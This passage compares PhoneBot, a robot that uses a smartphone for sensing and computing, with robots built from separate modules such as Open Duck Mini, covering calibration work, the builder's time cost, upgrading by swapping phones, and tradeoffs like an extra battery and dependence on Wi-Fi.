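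A phone also saves work. Hou and colleagues point out that separate sensor modules need precise mounting and calibration. SLAM software, for example, requires the exact position and orientation of the camera relative to the IMU. In a phone, both come fixed in one case. A builder with separate parts has to mount them, wire them, install their software and measure their positions. If this takes five hours and the builder's time is worth $20 an hour, the phone saves another $100, nearly as much as it saves on parts.

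Parts lists leave out the builder's time, so they understate PhoneBot's advantage for beginners and teachers. But using a phone also adds some work, such as keeping a second battery charged and checking that the app runs on the chosen phone model.

Hou and colleagues also see an advantage in the second-hand phone market and the yearly release of new phones. A builder could upgrade PhoneBot's camera and processor together by swapping in a better phone of similar size and weight, without rewiring the body. In a robot built from separate parts, a new computer may need different connectors, a different power supply and new camera software.

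Open Duck Mini's setup is more practical for someone who wants to study only walking. A $30 IMU and a basic computer are enough, the robot has one battery to charge, and its balance does not depend on Wi-Fi.
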